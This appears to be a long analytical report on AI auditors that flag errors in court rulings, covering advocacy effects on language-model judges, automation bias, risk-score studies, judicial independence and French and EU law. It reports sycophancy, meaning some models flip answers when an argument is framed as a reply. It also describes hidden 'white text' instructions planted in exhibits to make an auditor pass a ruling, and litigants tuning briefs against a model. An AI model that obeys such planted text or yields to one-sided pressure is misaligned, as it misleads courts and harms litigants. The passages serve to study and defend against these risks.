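Suttle and Lillis measured how much skillful argument affects language models that decide cases. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote short arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty set-ups acted as judges. Some were the same model with different reasoning settings, and two also served as advocates. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

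Every judge favored some advocates over others. The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58 and 71 percent of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 to more than 90 percent.

A good judge should respond to good arguments, so a result above 50 percent is not necessarily a fault. If an advocate wins by pointing out a precedent the judge overlooked, the decision may be better. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered. When they gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, the gap between strong and weak advocates narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, though never by a statistically significant amount. However, the models consistently rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, while neither of the two law graduates did. The models may have been responding partly to features that lawyers don't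 value. The study did not compare the models with human judges in the same cases, so it cannot show whether the models were unusually easy to sway.

The effect of argument order is harder to defend. The researchers reran the cases between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the two sides in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11 percent of cases when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and in 58 percent when the judge was GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 nano had also seemed the least persuadable judge, but that now seems to reflect an inability to tell the arguments apart more than independence. A court could detect this weakness by running an auditor a second time with the parties' arguments swapped and treating any change in the result as a sign that it is unreliable.

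An auditor may be easier to sway than a judge because it could hear from only one side. Suttle and Lillis also had each model decide a case without seeing any arguments, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. The strongest models mostly kept their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7 to 11 percent of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in up to 93 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11 percent of cases when it saw only the new argument, but in 55 percent when the argument was presented as a reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

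Newer models may be steadier, and the cases were deliberately hard. But a court that ran its auditor on a losing party's petition would be using the one-sided format in which many of these models were least reliable. The ruling alone is one-sided in the other direction, because it is written to justify its own result. It would be safer to give the auditor both sides' briefs along with the ruling.

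### Filings written for the machine

Litigants could also tailor their documents to influence the auditor, since the losing side would want the ruling flagged and the winning side would not. Copus gives the example of a model that has learned to associate elite law firms with a high chance of reversal. If the model's predictions helped decide appeals, litigants might hire such firms merely to raise their predicted chance of reversal.

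Copus's main reply is that litigants have much less to gain from manipulating an auditor that only directs attention than one that decides appeals. A flag gets a litigant only a closer look, and a weak case will probably still fail. Manipulation would also require sacrifices and might not work. Many of the facts that the model uses come from the trial court, where few litigants would weaken their case just to influence a later audit. An attempt could also backfire, because the effect of one party's choices may depend on the other's. Critics usually count it as a defect that a complex model's scores are hard to explain, but here that gives some protection against manipulation.

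If gaming still became a problem, Copus suggests that courts use only information that is hard to manipulate, or average several equally accurate models that rely on different information. Copus admits that nobody can predict how much gaming would occur and that courts would have to monitor it.

This is a fairly convincing defense of a model that relies mainly on facts about the earlier litigation. It is weaker for an auditor that processes the text of filings, and Copus lists the text of briefs among the information a model could use. Rewording a brief is much easier than changing law firms, and a litigant with access to a similar language model could test twenty versions privately and file the one that worked best. The protection that secrecy provides could also disappear, since Copus suggests that companies such as Westlaw and Lexis might sell error estimates to litigants. Averaging several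 language models may not help much if they share weaknesses.

The reply also works better for attempts to attract the auditor's attention than for attempts to avoid it. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag after a few hours. But if the winning side keeps a wrong ruling from being flagged, nobody looks at it, and the other party may never learn of the error. Random review of unflagged rulings is the main protection against this, so it is worth funding even when the auditor appears to work well.

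Hidden instructions are a cruder method. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns about "white text", which computers can detect but human readers cannot see, for example because it is white on a white background. Someone could use it to hide instructions to a language model in an ordinary-looking document. If an AI auditor followed such an instruction in an exhibit, it might pass a ruling it would otherwise have flagged, and a person reading the printed exhibit would see nothing wrong.

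A court can reduce this risk by giving the auditor only the text that appears on the printed page and comparing that text with the full contents of the file. The party who filed it should explain any difference. An auditor that processes only the judge's ruling is less exposed, because the parties did not write it, but it cannot detect that the judge ignored a key document or misquoted a witness. Using more of the case file allows an auditor to find more kinds of error but also exposes it to more material from people with a reason to mislead it.

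## How judges respond to a machine that disagrees with them

The value of an audit depends on both the auditor's accuracy and how people respond to its flags. A reviewer may accept a wrong flag and change a correct ruling. Psychologists call this automation bias when the reviewer trusts the machine without enough checking. A reviewer may also ignore a correct flag and leave the error in place. Judges who know a machine will check their work may rule differently in later cases to avoid being flagged.

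An audit can do more harm than good if reviewers accept too many false flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 rulings, the auditor raised 465 true flags and 1,330 false ones. Suppose reviewers act on 80 percent of the true flags, correcting 372 rulings. If they also act on 10 percent of the false flags, they make 133 correct rulings wrong, for a net reduction of 239 errors. If they act on more than 28 percent of the false flags, the audit creates more errors than it removes. In a court where only 1 percent of rulings are wrong, the break-even point is about 5 percent.

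The best field evidence on how judges treat a machine's advice comes from risk scores, which judges see before they decide.

### How often judges follow risk scores

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

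Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s to divert low-risk offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

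One reason judges ignored the advice was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more and so get high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. These judges were pursuing a goal that the score left out, and an auditor that compared sentences with risk alone would have flagged their leniency as a mistake.

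Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, testing the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, in 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time but made about as many mistakes about reoffending as judges who did not see it. Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70 percent figure does not show that it persuaded anyone. A trial of this size could also miss a small effect.

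Other studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review suggest the same. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and see little sign that judges over-rely on them. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

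### When advice does sway judges

An average effect can be small even if the advice strongly influences some decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, returned to the Kentucky reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 percent of cases. The main change was that the state attached a recommendation to the risk level.

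For defendants near the cutoff, the recommendation by itself made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to set no money bail. The effect was clearest for people with misdemeanor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score gave judges almost no new information, but decisions to set no money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. The overall release rate may have risen much less, because some defendants released without money bail would previously have paid bail and been released anyway.

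Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge because, if a released defendant commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have similarly protected judges from political criticism for leniency they already thought right.

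An AI flag on a ruling would expose the reviewing judge to blame for leaving the ruling alone. If the judge finds nothing wrong and clears it, but a higher court later reverses it, the record will show that the judge had a warning. Sending the case back is therefore safer for the judge, even if the flag is probably wrong.

There is also evidence that judges follow mistaken advice. Albright describes a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl. Officials applied the guidelines by filling in worksheets, and arithmetic mistakes on some worksheets made the recommended sentence too high or too low. These mistakes changed the sentences that judges imposed. No AI was involved, but a worksheet mistake closely resembles a false flag from an AI auditor, because it gave judges an official-looking result that they could have checked and often did not.

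Judges may also respond to the same information differently depending on whom it concerns. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes a 2020 study by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, in which judges who received risk information gave harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. An auditor that was equally accurate for rich and poor litigants could still affect them unequally if reviewers acted on its flags differently for each group.

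### Whether judges' overrides help

Overriding a machine's recommendation is sensible if the judge has information that the machine lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges had such information, using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

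The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Matching the rates separates skill from leniency, because a judge can choose to release more people than the algorithm recommends without misjudging who is risky. The researchers used more lenient judges' cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, much as the New York bail study had done.

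On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with following the algorithm. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges used the facts in the algorithm's data in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the worse judges attached much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug problems and money. Age, politics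 and years on the bench did not distinguish the two groups, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

A court that relies on seniority to choose who reviews flags could choose badly. Testing candidates on cases with known answers would work better.

The result does not mean that judges should always defer. In the randomized trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone, largely because the tool recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who ignored that advice were often right to do so. In most fields of law, researchers cannot score overrides this way because no later event shows who was right.

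### From scores before a decision to flags after one

This evidence on risk scores applies only partly to flags on finished rulings, because judges see the scores before they have a position to defend. A judge whose ruling is flagged has already committed to a view, probably in writing, and may resist admitting a mistake. A colleague or higher-court judge who receives the flag instead has less reason to be defensive but also knows less about the case.

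Another difference is that judges in the bail studies saw a score in every case, and it often agreed with them, while a reviewer who sees only flagged rulings gets advice only about possible mistakes. If three-quarters of those flags are false, as in the main example, the reviewer may quickly learn to dismiss them. When a reviewer has many flags and little time, ignoring correct flags may be a bigger danger than accepting false ones.

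The closest evidence on checks that come after a decision is from professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. Umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches from before challenges were introduced with 589 from after. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both periods, so they could identify umpires' mistakes even when nobody challenged.

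For balls landing within 10 centimeters of the line, umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the kind of mistake they made changed. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing just outside the line, while wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing just inside it.

The rules of tennis may explain why umpires prefer to call close balls in. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point usually ends. But a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and the umpire must then decide in front of everyone whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to an argument. Umpires also adjusted during matches. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call than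 after it had upheld one.

The comparison has weaknesses. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when the researchers compared only events observed both with and without it, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. A judge also has much longer to think than an umpire and must give reasons. But a 2026 revision of the paper cites new studies that found umpires also adjust their calls in Major League Baseball, which introduced a challenge system that year.

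If judges behave similarly, auditing only one kind of result could push them toward other results. When the inspector general examined Insight, the Social Security Administration required staff to run it only on decisions that gave claimants everything they asked for. A judge who disliked flags could have avoided the compulsory check by denying the claim or granting only part of it. No study shows that judges did this, and the agency's plan to check denials as well would have reduced the incentive.

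Flags from a language model raise a further problem because they can come with a written argument. A judge can disregard a risk score without rebutting any reasoning, but a fluent explanation of why the ruling misreads the statute is harder to set aside, whether or not it is right. The earlier stability tests showed that language models can argue either side of a close case without any obvious flaw. Evidence that judges don't over-rely on risk scores therefore offers limited reassurance about language models.

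Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page order in the usual way, released it, and then had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public filings. Rodriguez estimates that such tools could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Because the order was already public, the draft could not influence it, so the experiment does not show how a judge would react to a draft that reached a different conclusion.

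### AI mistakes in judges' chambers

Checking can fail when a court's own staff make the mistakes, as it did with the flawed rulings that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew in July 2025. Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied that October.

Neals blamed a law student intern who had used generative AI even though the student's school prohibited it in internships. He then banned staff from using AI for research and drafting. Wingate told Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help write a draft, which had gone onto the public docket before the chambers' usual review.

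Both rulings went out under a judge's name with errors that a careful reader with access to the cited cases could have found. A judge's signature is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the text. The lawyers who caught the errors knew the case and had a reason to look closely. People who appeal without a lawyer don't have this protection, so an automated check of quotations and party names would probably help them most.

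Neither episode proves that workload was the cause. But workload is one of the main reasons judges give for using AI, and it would affect the review of flags in the same way. The main example allowed two hours for each flag. One full-time reviewer working about 1,800 hours a year would have only about one hour for each of the 1,795 flags. The reviewer would have to save time by either trusting the auditor's explanation or dismissing flags that look unfamiliar.

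A third episode concerned Rodriguez, the judge who had compared an AI draft with a finished order. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, an election case from his court. Judge Edith Jones wrote in the opinion, "Shoddy hypothetical analysis is not what our federal system requires," according to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026). A footnote to that sentence says Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on parts of a Texas election case. The footnote, which the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces, also includes Grassley's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

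In the footnote, the court admits that it did not know whether Rodriguez had used AI in the case before it, and it identifies no mistake that AI had caused. LegalTech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) objects that the newspaper article showed Rodriguez using the tools responsibly. That criticism seems fair. If the court thought the analysis was poor, it could have said so without guessing how the judge had produced it.

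The episode also gives other judges a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Rodriguez drew criticism by speaking openly, and a judge who used the same tools in secret would have avoided it. Similarly, a judge who says they corrected a draft because of an auditor's flag might be accused of letting a machine decide. To avoid this, judges could hide or ignore flags, which would make it harder for the court to learn how well its auditor works.

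### Conformity and the development of the law

An auditor that flags departures from the usual pattern puts pressure on judges to follow it. Suppose judges grant 20 percent of a certain kind of claim, and the auditor flags many of the grants as unusual. Some judges find the flags embarrassing and start denying claims they would otherwise have granted, so the grant rate falls by a quarter each year, from 20 percent to 15, then 11, then 8. Each time the court retrains the auditor on recent rulings, grants look more unusual. The judges increasingly agree with one another, although the law has not changed and the original 20 percent may have been right.

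New legal rules often begin when one judge departs from earlier rulings. For example, a judge decides that an old rule about paper letters should apply differently to email, other judges find the reasoning convincing, and in time it becomes the usual view. A pattern-based auditor would flag the first such ruling because nobody had ruled that way before. If the prospect of being flagged discourages the judge from ruling that way, other judges never see the argument.

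Copus responds to the criticism that a model of past decisions would tie a court to the past, known as status quo bias. Judges who review a flagged decision remain free to approve it. Copus also proposes choosing the model that best predicts the court's decisions in the most recent year, so that older rulings count only if they help predict current ones and the predictions change when the court changes its mind. Finally, Copus proposes that judges give every case a minimum level of attention, whatever the model estimates, so that new kinds of good argument can succeed and enter the data.

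Flags could even speed up legal change under this plan. A novel ruling that might have gone unnoticed would reach the whole court, which could adopt it as precedent.

This answer works well for the reviewers but less well for the judge who writes the ruling. Updating the model each year helps later judges who follow a new approach, but the model still flags the first judge to try it. Copus thinks seeing an error estimate could influence a judge's view of a case, but is unlikely to. The Kentucky evidence casts some doubt on this, because judges there changed their decisions when the state added a recommendation to scores they could already see.

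Copus also proposes a public "high-risk" list of unpublished decisions that depart widely from the court's pattern, which would increase the pressure. In a sample list for the Ninth Circuit in 2010 and 2011, three judges had each sat on panels that issued more than ten such decisions, while others had one or two. The list is meant to discourage judges from disposing of controversial cases in brief opinions that set no precedent. A judge could stay off it by publishing a full opinion, as Copus wants, but writing one takes time, and it is easier to decide the case the way the model predicts.

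The pressure to conform depends on what the auditor measures. An auditor that checks whether a fine exceeds the legal maximum discourages only unlawful fines. If an auditor measures how far a ruling departs from a pattern, a court could reduce the pressure by withholding the audit's results from the judge until the ruling is final and by recording how often reviewers approve flagged rulings. If reviewers approve most of them, judges will have less reason to think a flag counts against them.

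### Making sure that reviewers really check

Many governments address the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies, including laws, official guidance and rules for particular risk tools. Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting its makers and the agency using it shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

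The finding that judges rarely over-rely on risk scores doesn't show that human oversight works, though it may seem to contradict Green. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm freely and made their results worse. Good oversight requires knowing when to disagree, and a judge who is willing to disagree may still lack that skill.

Green's argument also applies to the people who review an AI auditor's flags. A court that answers every worry about false alarms by pointing to human review assumes that the review works. Green would have an agency show evidence that people can oversee a system, and win public approval, before adopting it. For an AI auditor, that evidence would come from measuring how often reviewers accept false flags and reject true ones.

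The European Union's AI Act takes a weaker approach. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). But working conditions, which the supplier doesn't control, also cause this bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. A warning on the screen will not help much if the reviewer has ten minutes for each case.

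Three practical measures could do more. One is to have reviewers read the ruling and the main documents, then write down whether they see an error, before they see the auditor's flag. This prevents the flag from shaping their first impression, though it may make them stubborn about a mistake they missed. It fails if reviewers receive only flagged rulings, because they will know that every file is under suspicion. The court could make one file in five an unflagged ruling, which in the main example would add about 450 files and 900 hours. Those files would also help show which errors the auditor misses.

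Courts could require each flag to include a reason that the reviewer can check. A reviewer can confirm or reject "The fine is more than five times the sum in paragraph 12" in a few minutes, unlike "This result is unusual". Albright's results suggest that the flag should not also recommend an outcome, since a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information. Longer explanations are riskier because a reviewer may accept a well-written argument without checking its sources.

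The third measure is to plant flags that the court knows to be false. It could attach plausible false flags to closed cases in which several experts found no error, then mix them with real flags. No litigant would be affected, and the court would learn how often reviewers accept false flags. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is difficult to prove because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been, a problem that planted flags largely solve.

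Reviewing 50 planted flags would take about 100 hours. If reviewers accepted 6 of them, the true acceptance rate would probably be between 6 and 24 percent. A rate in that range is below the 28 percent break-even point in the main example, but it could be far above the 5 percent break-even point for a court that makes few errors.

Planted flags may also keep reviewers alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and performed better. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Reviewers who know that some flags are deliberately false might likewise read more carefully. But they might also start rejecting everything, so the court should plant some true flags too and track how many the reviewers dismiss.

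## Judicial independence, legitimacy and the law

Even an accurate auditor with careful reviewers could do damage if it gave the wrong people power over judges or made the public doubt sound rulings. Critics can also object that only a court may correct a judge, and that an auditor which keeps finding new errors would keep old disputes from ending. These objections are much more serious for some kinds of auditor than for others. Several laws and court guidelines already affect auditing, although most seem aimed at judges who use AI rather than at AI that checks judges.

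### Who controls the auditor

Someone has to decide what the auditor counts as an error, which past rulings it learns from and how high a score triggers a flag. Each choice can push judges toward certain rulings without anyone giving an order. A justice ministry that wanted fewer asylum grants could train the auditor on a period when judges denied nearly every claim, so that it flagged grants. The ministry could also set a lower threshold for flagging grants than for flagging denials and describe this as protecting public money. A judge could refuse an outright order to deny claims, or make it public. Flags are harder to resist because each one is formally only a request for review.

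The pressure would be greatest if flags counted toward promotion or discipline, and flag counts are a poor measure of a judge's work. Suppose three judges each issue 200 rulings a year, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 86 percent, as in the earlier example. A judge who made no errors would receive about 28 flags, one who made 10 errors about 36, and one who made 20 errors about 44. Chance alone would often change these counts by five or more. If the judge who made no errors heard unusual cases, on which the auditor's specificity fell to 80 percent, that judge would receive about 40 flags, more than the judge who made 10 errors.

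The company that supplies an AI auditor could also gain influence. Legaltech Monitor's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026) lists three risks that UNESCO's guidelines for courts highlight: private companies that control judicial tools and put profit before fairness, manipulation through biased outputs, and pressure on courts to adopt AI without safeguards. Such a company might also have lawsuits before the judges it audits.

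Supporters of auditing can reply that judges already work under people with power over them. Governments appoint appeal judges, and court presidents often influence assignments and careers. An AI auditor is at least easier to test for bias. Testers could give it the same ruling twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether its assessment changed. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably test a human judge this way. Nor can anyone reliably test a court president who quietly passes over a judge for promotion.

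This reply depends on whoever controls the auditor allowing such tests, and a government that wanted to pressure judges would have little reason to allow them. It also doesn't justify using flags in personnel decisions. American federal law already separates legal mistakes from misconduct to some extent, since a chief judge may dismiss a misconduct complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. Flags on disputed legal questions should likewise stay out of disciplinary files. The objection is strong enough to rule out promoting or punishing judges by their flag counts, but it is much weaker against a court that audits its own rulings to correct them.

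### Correction without a hearing

A higher court has authority to overturn a ruling partly because it hears both sides and gives reasons, whereas an AI auditor hears neither side. Chen and colleagues discuss two theorists who consider such procedures essential to law. Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it let the people affected present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that these procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

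American courts usually let the parties choose which issues to raise, which helps keep the judge from acting as one side's lawyer. A court that searches its own rulings for mistakes takes on some of that lawyer's role. For example, a tenant might lose a claim against a landlord and not appeal. If an AI auditor then flags the ruling, a reviewing judge agrees, and the court reverses, the landlord has lost to an argument that the tenant never made and that the landlord had no chance to answer.

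One answer is that an AI needs no authority to flag an error, because flagging it doesn't change the ruling. Law clerks and professors also point out judges' mistakes without the power to overturn a ruling. The court that acts on the flag has that power, and it can hear the parties first.

That answer works if the court shows both sides the flag and lets them respond before it changes the result, but not if the reviewer treats the flag as private advice. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) takes a similar view of generative AI, which produces text or other content. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) include equal access for all parties to the AI's output among their safeguards.

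Openness conflicts with the need to seal an AI auditor's flags while testing it. A court can reasonably keep the flags secret during a test in which nobody acts on them, but once a judge wants to use a flag to reopen a case, the parties need to see it.

### Cases that never end

Suppose a court has 100,000 final rulings, all of them correct, and checks them with an AI auditor that has a specificity of 99 percent. The auditor would wrongly flag about 1,000. If the court switched the next year to a new version that had the same specificity but made different mistakes, it would flag about 1,000 again, nearly all of them new. After five such versions, about 4,900 rulings would have been falsely flagged at least once, or fewer if the versions shared mistakes, as language models often do. If any flag could reopen a case, no winning party could be sure that the dispute was over.

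A court doesn't have to reopen a case because an AI audit flags an error. It can apply the same appeal deadlines and exceptions that the law sets for other errors. Finality also matters more in some cases than in others, because a buyer who has paid for a house in reliance on a judgment has a strong claim to keep it, while nobody has a comparable claim to keep a wrongly convicted person in prison.

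It is harder to decide what to do when an audit correctly identifies an error after the ruling has become final. The court would then be knowingly leaving in place a mistake that nobody had noticed before. Justice Jackson's remark that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final is easier to accept when nobody has a list of the mistakes. A court that audits old cases may therefore face strong pressure to loosen its rules on finality, even if it never intended to. Auditing drafts, or rulings still open to appeal, largely avoids this problem.

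### Public lists of suspect rulings

In the main example of 10,000 rulings, a published list of flags would contain 1,795 rulings, 1,330 of which were correctly decided. Many readers would take it for a list of errors. Losing parties would have an official-looking reason to believe that the court had wronged them, and politicians who wanted more control over the courts could quote the total. Judges would find it hard to defend themselves because they generally don't argue about their cases in public.

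Higher courts already publish their reversals, and each one is a public finding that another court was wrong. But a reversal follows a hearing and gives reasons, while a flag is only a suspicion. This is a good argument for publishing the errors that reviewers confirm and withholding the names of cases with unreviewed flags. The court should also publish how many flags it received and how many its reviewers rejected. Complete secrecy could harm trust even more if a newspaper discovered that the court had hidden a list of 1,795 doubtful rulings.

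### What people think of AI judges

The best-known experiments on public attitudes concern AI that replaces the judge. Chen and colleagues ran two of them. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population, each read one of three stories about a man who made a request in court and was refused. He asked for a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

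The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. All the stories described the decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings:

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
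| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentencing | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Across all three cases, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower for fairness than a human's. The gap looks larger in sentencing, but the three gaps did not differ significantly. The kind of case mattered more than who decided it, since participants thought an algorithm's sentencing procedure was fairer than a human arbitrator's handling of the camera dispute. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and clear reasoning by 0.31.

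In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. Human judges scored 0.58 points higher than AI judges. A hearing added 0.29 points and clear reasoning added 0.30, and neither effect differed significantly between human and AI judges. An AI judge who held a hearing and reasoned clearly scored about as well as a human judge who did neither, but a human judge who did both scored highest.

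The researchers then estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. They attributed 12 percent to whether the judge understood Smith's perspective and only 2 percent to whether Smith had a chance to speak. These percentages depend on a strong assumption that the researchers acknowledge they could not verify. It could fail if, for example, participants who disliked the procedure rated it as inaccurate for that reason.

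Neither experiment tested an auditor, and Chen and colleagues say they did not study AI as an aid to human judges. The public might object much less to an auditor, because humans still make the decisions. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) describes greater acceptance of AI that handles an initial search for information, which is closer to an auditor's job. But Chen and colleagues cite a study by Ric Simmons in which people were skeptical of judges who used predictive algorithms.

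There is no evidence yet on how people react when the auditor flags their own cases. A losing litigant who learns that a reviewer dismissed the auditor's flag on the ruling might trust the court less than one who never heard of the audit. A winning litigant might feel that the court had taken the victory away. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, so attitudes may have changed since.

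### The harm done by hidden errors

The objections to auditing mainly protect judges, winning parties and the standing of the courts. A person who lost because of a court's mistake also has a claim to fair treatment. If people trust a court because they think it decides accurately and carefully, and it often doesn't, their trust is undeserved and may collapse when the errors become known.

Appeals do little for people with small claims. If a tenant wrongly loses a $3,000 deposit and an appeal would cost $10,000, the tenant will sensibly give up, and the error will stay hidden. A company that owns 5,000 apartments and loses on the same legal point has good reason to appeal, because a favorable precedent will save it money in later cases. Appeals therefore tend to correct the errors that matter to wealthy litigants who are often in court. An AI program could check the tenant's ruling as cheaply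 as the company's.

This argument is stronger for a program that compares rulings with the statute than for a model trained on past appeals, because those appeals may reflect the courts' neglect of such cases.

How much an audit helps the tenant also depends on what the court does after an error is flagged. If the court only tells the tenant about a possible error, the tenant still can't afford to appeal. If the court reviews the ruling on its own initiative, the tenant gets real help, but the court takes on work it normally leaves to the parties. That departure seems justified for the poorest litigants, provided the landlord can respond.

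### France's ban on profiling judges

France has the law most directly aimed at people who analyze judges. Since 2019, it has banned any reuse of the identity data of judges or court clerks that has the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The wording comes from *Amendement No 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), which members of the governing party proposed in November 2018. According to the amendment, violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

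The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings of judges, such as claims that one is harsher than another or sides more often with women than with men. Professor Loïc Cadiet's report of January 2018 had recommended a milder approach of transparency, light public control and certification for "predictive" legal tools, according to a French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a developer of SupraLegem, a French site that analyzed judges' decisions, defends the ban. The developer, who writes as pommedeterresautee, warns that scores for individual judges enable targeting, personal campaigns against judges and "forum shopping", in which litigants try to get their case before a favorable judge. The developer also argues that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis the site did.

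Judges' names are more useful for other kinds of analysis. The comparison of asylum grant rates in Miami, for example, required knowing who decided each case. Opponents of the French ban argued in a constitutional challenge that better knowledge of judges' habits would make litigants more equal, but the challenge failed.

An auditor that checks whether a fine exceeds the legal maximum doesn't need the judge's name, so it seems to be allowed under this law. A model like Copus's, which uses the trial judge's identity to predict reversal, would probably violate the law if built from published French decisions. The amendment concerned decisions the courts release as open data, so it is less clear whether the ban covers a court's confidential audit of its own files. The ban protects judges from hostile outsiders, but it leaves the public dependent on the courts to discover and disclose a judge's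 bias.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies some court software as high-risk, so its suppliers must meet requirements that include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. According to CEPEJ, the category includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to concrete facts.

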